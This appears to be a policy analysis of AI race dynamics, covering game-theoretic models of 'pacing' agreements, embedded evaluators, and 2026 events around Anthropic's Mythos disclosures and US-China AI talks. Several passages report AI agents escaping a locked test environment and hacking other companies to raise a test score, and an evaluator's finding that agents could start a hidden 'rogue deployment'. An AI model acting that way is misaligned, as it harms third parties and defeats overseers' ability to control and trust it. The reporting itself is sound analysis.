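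*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to trample them, an approach that doesn't depend on showing them how close a project is to success. Even a modest increase in rivals' confidence could be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises would achieve even this. They say Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise that superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

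## Disclosure as a condition for slowing down together

Two rivals might also hold back without threatening to attack each other. Perhaps both would rather go slowly, but neither trusts the other to do the same. If each can see how fast the other is moving, each can promise to go slowly for as long as the other does. The punishment for breaking the promise is that the race starts again. Disclosure then lets each side catch the other cheating, which is different from spurring rivals on or calming them.

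People at the leading AI companies took up this idea in 2026 and called it "pacing", which means holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match.

### The calls of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training, and that Sam Altman, a leading advocate of going faster, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

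A week later, in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for slowing down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) quoted them as explaining that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down.

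Amodei went further on 12 September. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the OpenAI break-in made him fear that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter, but that an extra year or two of safety research now could greatly reduce the risk.

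His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition between companies makes such agreements legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach a similar agreement with authoritarian ones.

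Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators' access would be permanent. Puel called this the first time a laboratory had promised to act alone, though he thought the measures were modest. Anthropic had agreed to outside observation but had not promised to slow down by any particular amount.

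*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. It also proposed legislation to require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely.

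It is still unclear what a company would have to do to keep such a promise. IFP, a Washington think tank, called "pacing" vague and suggested a conditional rule. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and how much is too much. A company that crossed the threshold would move staff and computing power from that research into products or safety work. IFP proposed this to avoid slowing innovation in general, but the rule would also make the promise easier to check. An inspector can compare a company's use of computing power with a threshold but cannot measure Amodei's "balanced rate" of development.

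### When two firms will pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once that firm exceeds this level, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

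Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but α is larger than β, so both firms gain if they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance together at g, the speed of safety research. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. A leader that is far beyond what safety research can handle won't wait, because it would give up a lot of growth during a long pause and still be exposed to disaster.

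Whether a pattern is stable depends on the hazard, λ, which is the rate at which disaster strikes once the leading firm is above the threshold. If the hazard is constant, there are two cutoffs:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not.
- When λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, both patterns are stable.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is stable.

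In the middle range, both firms would do better if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The slowdown provides a short period of safety but ends the leader's lead, and the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

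Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace themselves give up less growth. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2. Funding safety research could therefore make a slowdown both easier to sustain and less necessary.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

In the model so far, each firm can always see the other's capability. In practice, rivals mostly see released products, while the best models stay inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the capability starts to earn profit and create danger.

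If a firm secretly starts to race and its rival notices after L units of time, the firm has by then gained a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the rival's slower pace as a fraction of full speed. The rival then races too, but it can't exceed full speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster occurs. A longer lag therefore creates a larger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat.

The calculation is simple if α is 1, β is 0.5, g is 0.5, r is 0.8 and the hazard is constant. Pacing forever is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 1.82 times the firm's current profit per unit of time. Cheating is worth

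B(L) = 1/(λ + 0.05) − e^(−(λ + 0.05)L) × [1/(λ + 0.05) − 1/(λ + 0.3)].

Firms will pace themselves as long as B(L) is no more than 1.82. The longest lag that meets this condition is L*.

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value of cheating, lag of 0.5 | Value of cheating, lag of 1 | Value of cheating, lag of 3 | Longest lag that sustains pacing (L*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.44 | 3.06 | None |
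| 0.35 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 0.86 |
| 0.45 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.85 | 2.60 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.59 | Any |

At a hazard of 0.20, both firms gain more from racing than from pacing, so they would race even if each could see all of the other's progress. At 0.55, they don't need transparency to keep pacing. Even a firm that could hide its progress forever would get only 1.67 by cheating, because the extra danger to itself outweighs the extra profit.

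Transparency matters when the hazard falls between those cases. At a hazard of 0.35, pacing survives only if hidden progress is discovered within 0.86 units of time. At 0.45, the limit is 2.60. Raising the hazard by less than a third therefore triples how long cheating can stay hidden without ruining the agreement.

These numbers don't translate into months. One unit of time is how long a racing firm would take to multiply its profit by about 2.7 if its rival stood still. At a discount rate of 0.8, profit one unit away is worth only 45% of profit today. If that unit were a year, a real company with this discount rate would be extremely impatient.

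Even a very short lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because in this version of the model joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Firms that expect each other to race may go on racing, so they still need a way to agree to start pacing.

The model unrealistically assumes that the lag also delays danger. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, not after a product launch. If a hidden system can cause a disaster before it earns anything, cheating is less attractive than it appears in the table. But a hidden system can also help build the next one. A cheater might then exceed the model's fixed top speed and build a larger lead before anyone noticed.

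### What embedded evaluators would have to report

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. The evaluator shortens the delay before rivals learn of that progress. A firm that accepts an evaluator can no longer cheat profitably, but its rival then has less reason to race.

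Amodei's reasoning is similar. He calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

METR's report of May 2026 is the nearest thing to a trial of this idea, but it addressed a different question: whether AI agents working inside the four companies METR inspected might deliberately cause harm there. METR looked at what the agents could do, why they might do it and whether they would get the chance. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

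That finding is useful for pacing because it is evidence about how large the hazard is, but it doesn't show whether any company had sped up. METR also avoided comparing the companies, so none of them could use the report to check on a rival. However, the companies had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

The timing would also be a problem. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its report on 19 May. If METR repeated the pilot annually on the same schedule, a company that started racing on 17 March could go unreported for 14 months. Evaluators present all year could notice much sooner. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes METR's conclusion that outside assessment should be independent and "sufficiently frequent".

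For the model's threat to work, news of a breach must reach the rival, not just a regulator or the public. A yes or no on whether a breach has occurred would be enough, as with the third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman imagined. This would avoid publishing the exact gap between close competitors. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, publishing that gap increases the danger when a small lead is worth a lot.

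Reports on each company have to be accurate as well as prompt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms observe each other after a lag but without error, and in the agreement that breaks down when the lag is too long, one breach ends the pacing permanently. Suppose evaluators report every quarter on two honest companies, and each report has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing each company. An agreement that ended with the first accusation would last about two and a half years on average. The companies would need a way to question an accusation before acting on it, which would lengthen the lag again.

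### Warnings that look like a ploy

The firms in the model know how dangerous it is to go too fast. Real companies have to learn this, often from a competitor that gains if they slow down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect the sender of exaggerating. Fear of falling behind may also lead both to demand so much evidence that even a compelling warning doesn't get them to act together. Selecting the most alarming evidence to strengthen a warning can backfire, because it makes all shared evidence less trustworthy.

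A small example shows how much a rival's suspicion can weaken a warning. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. It also believes the leader would always warn of a real danger, but would warn half the time even if there were no danger. After a warning, the rival should put the chance of danger at only 33%. If the rival could check the evidence and expose nine out of ten false warnings, a warning that survived the check should raise its estimate to 83%.

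The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the recipient can almost verify it alone. This favours sharing the test instead of a summary of the results. It also means warnings work best between close competitors, because a company with a much weaker model can't reproduce behaviour that appears only in the leader's model, however openly the leader describes it.

Amodei's essay drew some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

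The OpenAI break-in was harder to dismiss as a ploy because it embarrassed the company that disclosed it, and the companies the agents attacked had their own reasons to find out what happened. Such incidents may persuade rivals better than a forecast from the leading project.

Even a rival that believes a warning may not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In this model, a limited disaster does little to slow the race unless it leads governments to change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for damage. It can even speed up the race if a competitor rates its own chances above its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh instead find that greater danger favours restraint. The results differ largely because of what the slower firm has to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning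 as long as there is no disaster, whereas a competitor that holds back and comes second in a winner-takes-all race has almost nothing left to lose.

### More firms and unequal fears

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, but the White House accord alone had six signatories. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories. Each one gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative example, three racing laboratories get through rapid AI takeoff in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69. If only one laboratory holds back, the race doesn't slow, because the others still gain as much from speeding up.

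An agreement is also more fragile when more companies are part of it. If each of two companies has a 10% chance of breaking it, both keep it 81% of the time. With six companies, all of them keep it only 53% of the time.

The companies also have to be similarly worried about the hazard. In the worked example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.45 will tolerate a lag of 2.60, but a rival that puts it at 0.35 will cheat at any lag above 0.86. The amount of transparency the agreement needs therefore depends on the less worried firm. If that firm puts the hazard at 0.20, it will race no matter what it can see.

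Companies could easily disagree about how fast AI is improving. IFP found that Anthropic's benchmarks showed its recent models improving faster than before, while Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no speed-up by August. IFP also thought it was unclear how much faster AI would improve if it did all AI research itself. Fudenberg and Koh's model counts only the profits firms would lose in a disaster, so companies that also cared about harm to other people would pace themselves more readily than it predicts.

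Governments may disagree even more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported the US Treasury's position that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. Someone can hold that position and still accept the danger. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that expects its rival to race would reason the same way, and good evidence that China was holding back would answer the objection. But Axios also reported that the administration regarded slowing down as a threat in its own right. If American leaders think losing to China would be about as bad as a disaster, seeing China slow down might only encourage them to pull ahead.

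### When disclosure helps the follower

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn how capable their rivals are, but not how to replicate those capabilities. Actual disclosures may reveal some of both, which would make a leader less willing to be watched because it would lose its lead sooner.

Yet for firms that are already evenly matched, leaks about methods could make pacing easier. Firms gain from cheating in the model because the cheater keeps its lead after the rival finds out. If the rival could quickly copy the cheater's work, that lead would be less valuable. Gan considers the extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

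Bostrom expected open science to make the race closer. His view and Gan's differ mainly over whether laboratories still gain an advantage by moving faster, which they don't in Gan's ideal case. But if laboratories published their findings a few months late or withheld the best ones, they could still gain by hurrying, and Bostrom's worry would apply again.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states competing to develop a technology whose accidents harm both. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous kind of research. Because the leader has already tested the technology it shares, the laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

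Shared knowledge would work better than money because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep to the deal. If the leader paid the laggard everything at once, the laggard could take the money and resume the race. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually be so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would have no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this and would refuse the deal.

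The gap size that allows a deal depends on the rewards. When early advances in AI bring only small benefits, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When early advances are valuable and the prize for winning is large, the laggard must be close enough to make the leader want a deal. In some cases the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

Stafford and Trager compare this exchange with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of that restraint. Critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. Sharing AI carries a greater risk of this kind, because the same improvement in programming ability can serve an ordinary product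 or automated AI research.

The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can probably hide discoveries from the laggard only by keeping them out of commercial products, which makes hiding them expensive. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because a leading company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and so benefit from a discovery for months without selling anything based on it.

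A slowdown might restrain some followers even without a bargain. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limiting only American companies would slow China too, because Chinese competitors would have less capable American models to draw on. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, America would lose less of its lead by slowing down than the Treasury fears. If they don't, they would continue at nearly full speed, and American companies could learn this only by watching them.

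## Anthropic's disclosures of 2026 and the reactions to them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company did not plan to release it to the public. Most of Anthropic's rivals could only read about the model, whereas OpenAI's rivals could try ChatGPT as soon as it came out. The announcement is therefore the closest thing yet to a test of what happens when a company describes a capability but withholds it. It isn't a clean test, because within six months the American government had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models for a time, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, and Anthropic had accused more Chinese laboratories of distillation.

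### The April announcement

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

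Anthropic let defenders use the model first through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. By June nearly 200 organisations had access, according to *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

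Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. Developers had already fixed the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, and it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* notes that Mozilla found more than 270 flaws in Firefox with the model's help. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it produces the same string. The company can therefore prove later what it knew in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

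In the announcement, Anthropic also named China among the states behind cyberattacks, and argued that the new abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". This would hardly have reassured a Chinese official, who would have learned that American companies had a powerful hacking tool and that its maker wanted China to stay behind.

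### The June report

On 4 June Anthropic published a second disclosure, *When AI builds itself*, which described how much of its AI development work the company had handed over to Claude. The disclosure's main figures came with substantial qualifications.

| Measure | Result | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of new code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
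| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | About 52 times, up from about 3 times in May 2025 | Depends on how much room for improvement the program leaves |
| How often Claude suggested a better next step than a researcher | 64% of 129 cases | Anthropic chose cases in which the researcher had taken a detour |
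| Progress on a set problem in AI safety | 97% of the possible improvement, against 23% for two researchers | The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models |

A footnote makes the fourth figure much less impressive. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The report concluded that Claude could carry out a well-defined experiment at least as well as skilled people, but was still much weaker at choosing goals. Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It made this offer before the wider calls for pacing that summer.

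Some expert readers misunderstood the figures. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, overstated the result, writing that Claude could run its own code 52 times faster than 11 months earlier, when in fact Claude had sped up a small test program. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) understated it, stating that a skilled researcher would typically need four to eight hours to match the 52-fold speed-up. A person needs that long to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

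Both also said Anthropic had warned that AI might be able to build its own successors in about two years, but the report gives no date. Jack Clark, one of its two authors, had separately put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028, and readers may have combined his estimate with the report. If analysts at a leading think tank and a leading university can misread a public document written in plain English, a government that relies on summaries could easily misjudge how far ahead a rival is.

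### From esteem to suspicion

Chinese commentators at first reacted fairly positively to the April announcement. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated early reactions, described the mood as slightly grudging respect and found few people loudly doubting the model's abilities. A writer for GeekPark, a Chinese technology site, defended Anthropic's reasoning that people would prepare for the threat only if they knew about it.

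Other commentators were more worried about what China would lose. Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, compared selling protection against the model's abilities to collecting protection money. It also predicted that if companies stopped selling their best models, weaker laboratories could not distil them or even learn how they solve problems. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC complained that Project Glasswing excluded all Chinese companies. They pointed out that Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same software as everyone else, but foreign companies would get the warnings and fixes first.

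This complaint was only partly justified. Once the developers of Linux or FFmpeg publish a fix, a Chinese bank can install it like anyone else. But Glasswing's members had a head start, and Chinese companies could not use the model to check their own software.

In June the commentary became more hostile. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, called the arrangement an "exclusive AI club". Li (2026) argued in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that China now had a fundamental national interest in having technology under its own control. Huxiu's article described American control over the model as a new form of hegemony and dismissed Anthropic's talk of a pause as fear-based marketing.

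The Fudan analysis developed the marketing argument in more detail. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, confidentially filed for a stock market listing a week later, on 1 June, and published *When AI builds itself* three days after that. The figures in it were a warning to the public about fast progress, but they were also evidence to investors that Anthropic was ahead.

The timing is suspicious, but a company can publish something true for commercial reasons. Commercial motives do make restraint less convincing. Anthropic went without revenue when it held back Claude in 2022, but in 2026 it planned to charge Glasswing's members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free use ran out. One Chinese commentator therefore saw the restriction partly as a way to keep prices high.

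By August Chinese officials were also afraid. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that they saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. They had reason beyond the announcement to see it as a weapon. According to the Fudan analysis, the Financial Times had reported on 5 June that six Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

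The reassurance argument depends on rivals fearing something worse than the truth. But these officials believed the disclosure and were alarmed by it, and their fears roughly matched what Anthropic had described.

### Restrictions in Washington and Beijing

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off access for all its customers. It objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability that worried the government.

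The restriction lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. An American official told Axios that it had got Anthropic to work with the administration. The Commerce Department's order fell well short of the kind of takeover Bostrom had discussed, but it showed that the government was willing to override a company's decisions about its own models.

However, the order followed a product release. The April announcement had not provoked a similar order, although Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview with American officials. The order is therefore better evidence about the effects of releasing a powerful model than of describing one.

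Beijing then considered restrictions of its own. On 7 July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent the past month talking to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the proposal covered both open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted the same kind of control that Washington had.

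The dates fit this explanation, since the American order came early in the month of meetings that Reuters described. But China presents its open models to poorer countries as a cheap tool for development, and Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* observes that such limits could undermine this message.

### Chinese rivals to Mythos

Chinese companies soon promised or launched their own versions. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted on X that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year, ChinaTalk reported. Later that month the security company 360 presented a tool for finding software flaws, which its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the Chinese Mythos. By mid-August Z.ai was claiming that its GLM-5.3 model rivalled Mythos 5 in cyber defence, and Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reported that ByteDance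 was also building a competitor.

Some of the work in this apparent race predated the disclosure that seemed to set it off. According to Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026), 360 had said in the months before late April that its AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws. Earlier in the year it had announced tools that helped turn flaws into working attacks. Zhou was interested in the subject as early as 2018, when he said that whoever mastered automated discovery of software flaws would have the upper hand in both attack and defence.

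The company may still have sped up after April. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that Zhou claimed 3,432 flaws in June, more than three times the April figure. But the Chinese government had confirmed only 105 of these, or about 3%, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). Confirmation takes time, so the others may be real too. The growth could also reflect better promotion after Mythos made the subject famous.

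Chinese laboratories learned little from the June report about what was possible. In March Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, had told policymakers and investors in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She already saw a practical way to achieve it, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

General progress is harder to date. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, 101 days after the Mythos announcement, and some rivals had taken about that long to respond to OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI gave hints about how it had trained o1 when it released the model, whereas the Mythos announcement explained little about method. In *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), Chinese experts attributed the models released that month to years of sustained investment. The article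 appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper that would be unlikely to credit an American company, but the explanation is plausible because such models take many months to plan and train.

### Capability, exclusion or hostility

Chinese developers had at least three possible reasons to respond to Anthropic. They might want the capability itself, resent being excluded from it, or distrust a company that openly wanted China to fall behind.

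Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said export restrictions had given the United States a strategic advantage, according to Resilience Media (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he also warned of "one-way transparency", meaning that Americans could search Chinese systems for weaknesses while China could not do the same to theirs. He concluded that China had to build its own tools. But Zhou sells security software and sits on China's top political advisory body, so he had a commercial and a political interest in making the threat sound urgent.

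His emphasis on export restrictions is also odd, because Anthropic had not sold Claude in China before the June order either. The order changed much more for customers in countries such as Japan. *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) reports that about two weeks after the order, the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched a model called Fugu, which it claimed was as powerful as Anthropic's best. Anthropic's views on China cannot explain why a company in Japan, an American ally, would want an alternative, but being excluded by the order can. Nobody builds a leading model in two weeks, though, so the order probably affected Fugu's launch date and advertising more than the decision to build it.

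Distrust of Anthropic was the main theme of a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that became popular in September. Liu wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which publishes its models. He also felt he had to join the race, because other companies would continue even if he slowed down. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, Liu's comparison would correspond to very high enmity.

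The April disclosure probably did not cause this hostility. Chinese programmers already called Claude "anti-China AI" in April, yet many liked using it, and press coverage of Mythos was respectful. By September, commenters on Liu's post and elsewhere were calling Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, attributes the change to Chinese technologists discovering that some Americans really did see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. They would have learned this more directly from the American restrictions and Amodei's statements about China than from a list of software flaws.

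Exclusion is the most common reason, appearing in the comments of Zhou, the IDC analysts and Li. It cannot be separated completely from capability, because people have little reason to object to being denied a weak model. The disclosure seems to have given existing Chinese projects a named target and a strong argument for support, much as the Soviet test of 1949 did for American advocates of the hydrogen bomb. The public evidence does not show how much extra money, staff or computing power the Chinese projects received as a result.

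### Anthropic's American rivals

American competitors mostly responded with criticism. Sam Altman had already accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" before the June report. In a policy proposal published on 2 June, OpenAI acknowledged that self-improving AI systems would be hard to govern, but saw only early signs of them. It argued that elected governments, not a single company, should set the pace of AI development. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of comparing AI to nuclear weapons so that regulation would protect it from cheaper open models.

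The Fudan analysis points out that nobody slowed down, and lists new products that Google and Meta released in the same week as the June report. These releases don't show that the report made anyone speed up, and Google's came out the day before it. In July, Elon Musk's company released Grok 4.5, which is three times the size of its predecessor, so the company must have started preparing it well before June. But OpenAI delayed its next major model, Sol, to consult the government. Anthropic itself released Fable 5 only five days after expressing interest in a slowdown. All these companies were already racing, so they may have had little room to speed up.

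### The governments return to AI

By April 2026, the United States and China had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans wanted to discuss misuse and the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions. On 24 April, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, an American Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argued that Mythos was probably an important reason for its inclusion.

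Its explanation concerns American interests more than Chinese fears. If the United States began reviewing powerful models before release and China did not, American companies would slow down and Chinese companies would catch up. Restrictions would also be of little use if criminals or terrorists could get the same abilities from the other country's models. Both problems are more urgent when the gap is small. Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind Mythos, and an American government institute put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the best American models.

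Geopolitechs infers this from the timing, and no official quoted in its article named Mythos as the reason for the talks. But the Wall Street Journal reported that the planned talks could cover attacks by groups using powerful open models, which is close to what Anthropic warned about in April.

The leaders discussed guardrails for AI at the May summit. In July Xi told an AI conference that the technology must always remain under human control. After another summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the name Trump now preferred for AI. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

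By then Mythos was only one of several causes. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies in July, and an incident channel would be more useful after a break-in like that than after an announcement. The agreement is a small step towards a confidence-building measure, but a channel can't reassure anyone until both governments know when to use it.

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but did not discuss what superintelligence meant. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

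The United States tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. This probably confirmed the suspicion, which Geopolitechs had described in May, that Washington used safety talks to hold China back. Some Chinese experts also feared that joint tests of AI models would become a cover for spying, and others doubted that a later American government would keep its promises. Alarm about a new capability can lead governments to negotiate without making them trust each other.

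### Whether defenders needed the warning

The best argument for the April disclosure is that the flaws existed whether or not Anthropic mentioned them. Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models before long, so defenders had limited time to fix their software. By June the model had helped find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough.

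Anthropic could have given most of this help privately, by letting its partners use the model without announcing it. The world would probably have learned of Mythos anyway, because more than 50 organisations, several of them direct competitors, had access from the start, and their employees would have talked. Anthropic could probably choose only when and how the news came out. The risk of a leak also helped persuade Truman to announce the Soviet atomic test in 1949.

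Publicity also helped defenders who did not have the model. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote to all operators of critical computer systems there, asking their boards to reassess the threat from AI. A private programme would not have prompted such a warning unless Singapore was part of it. Access to the best models still matters, though. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), a security researcher worried that restricting the best American models would leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks as Chinese models improved.

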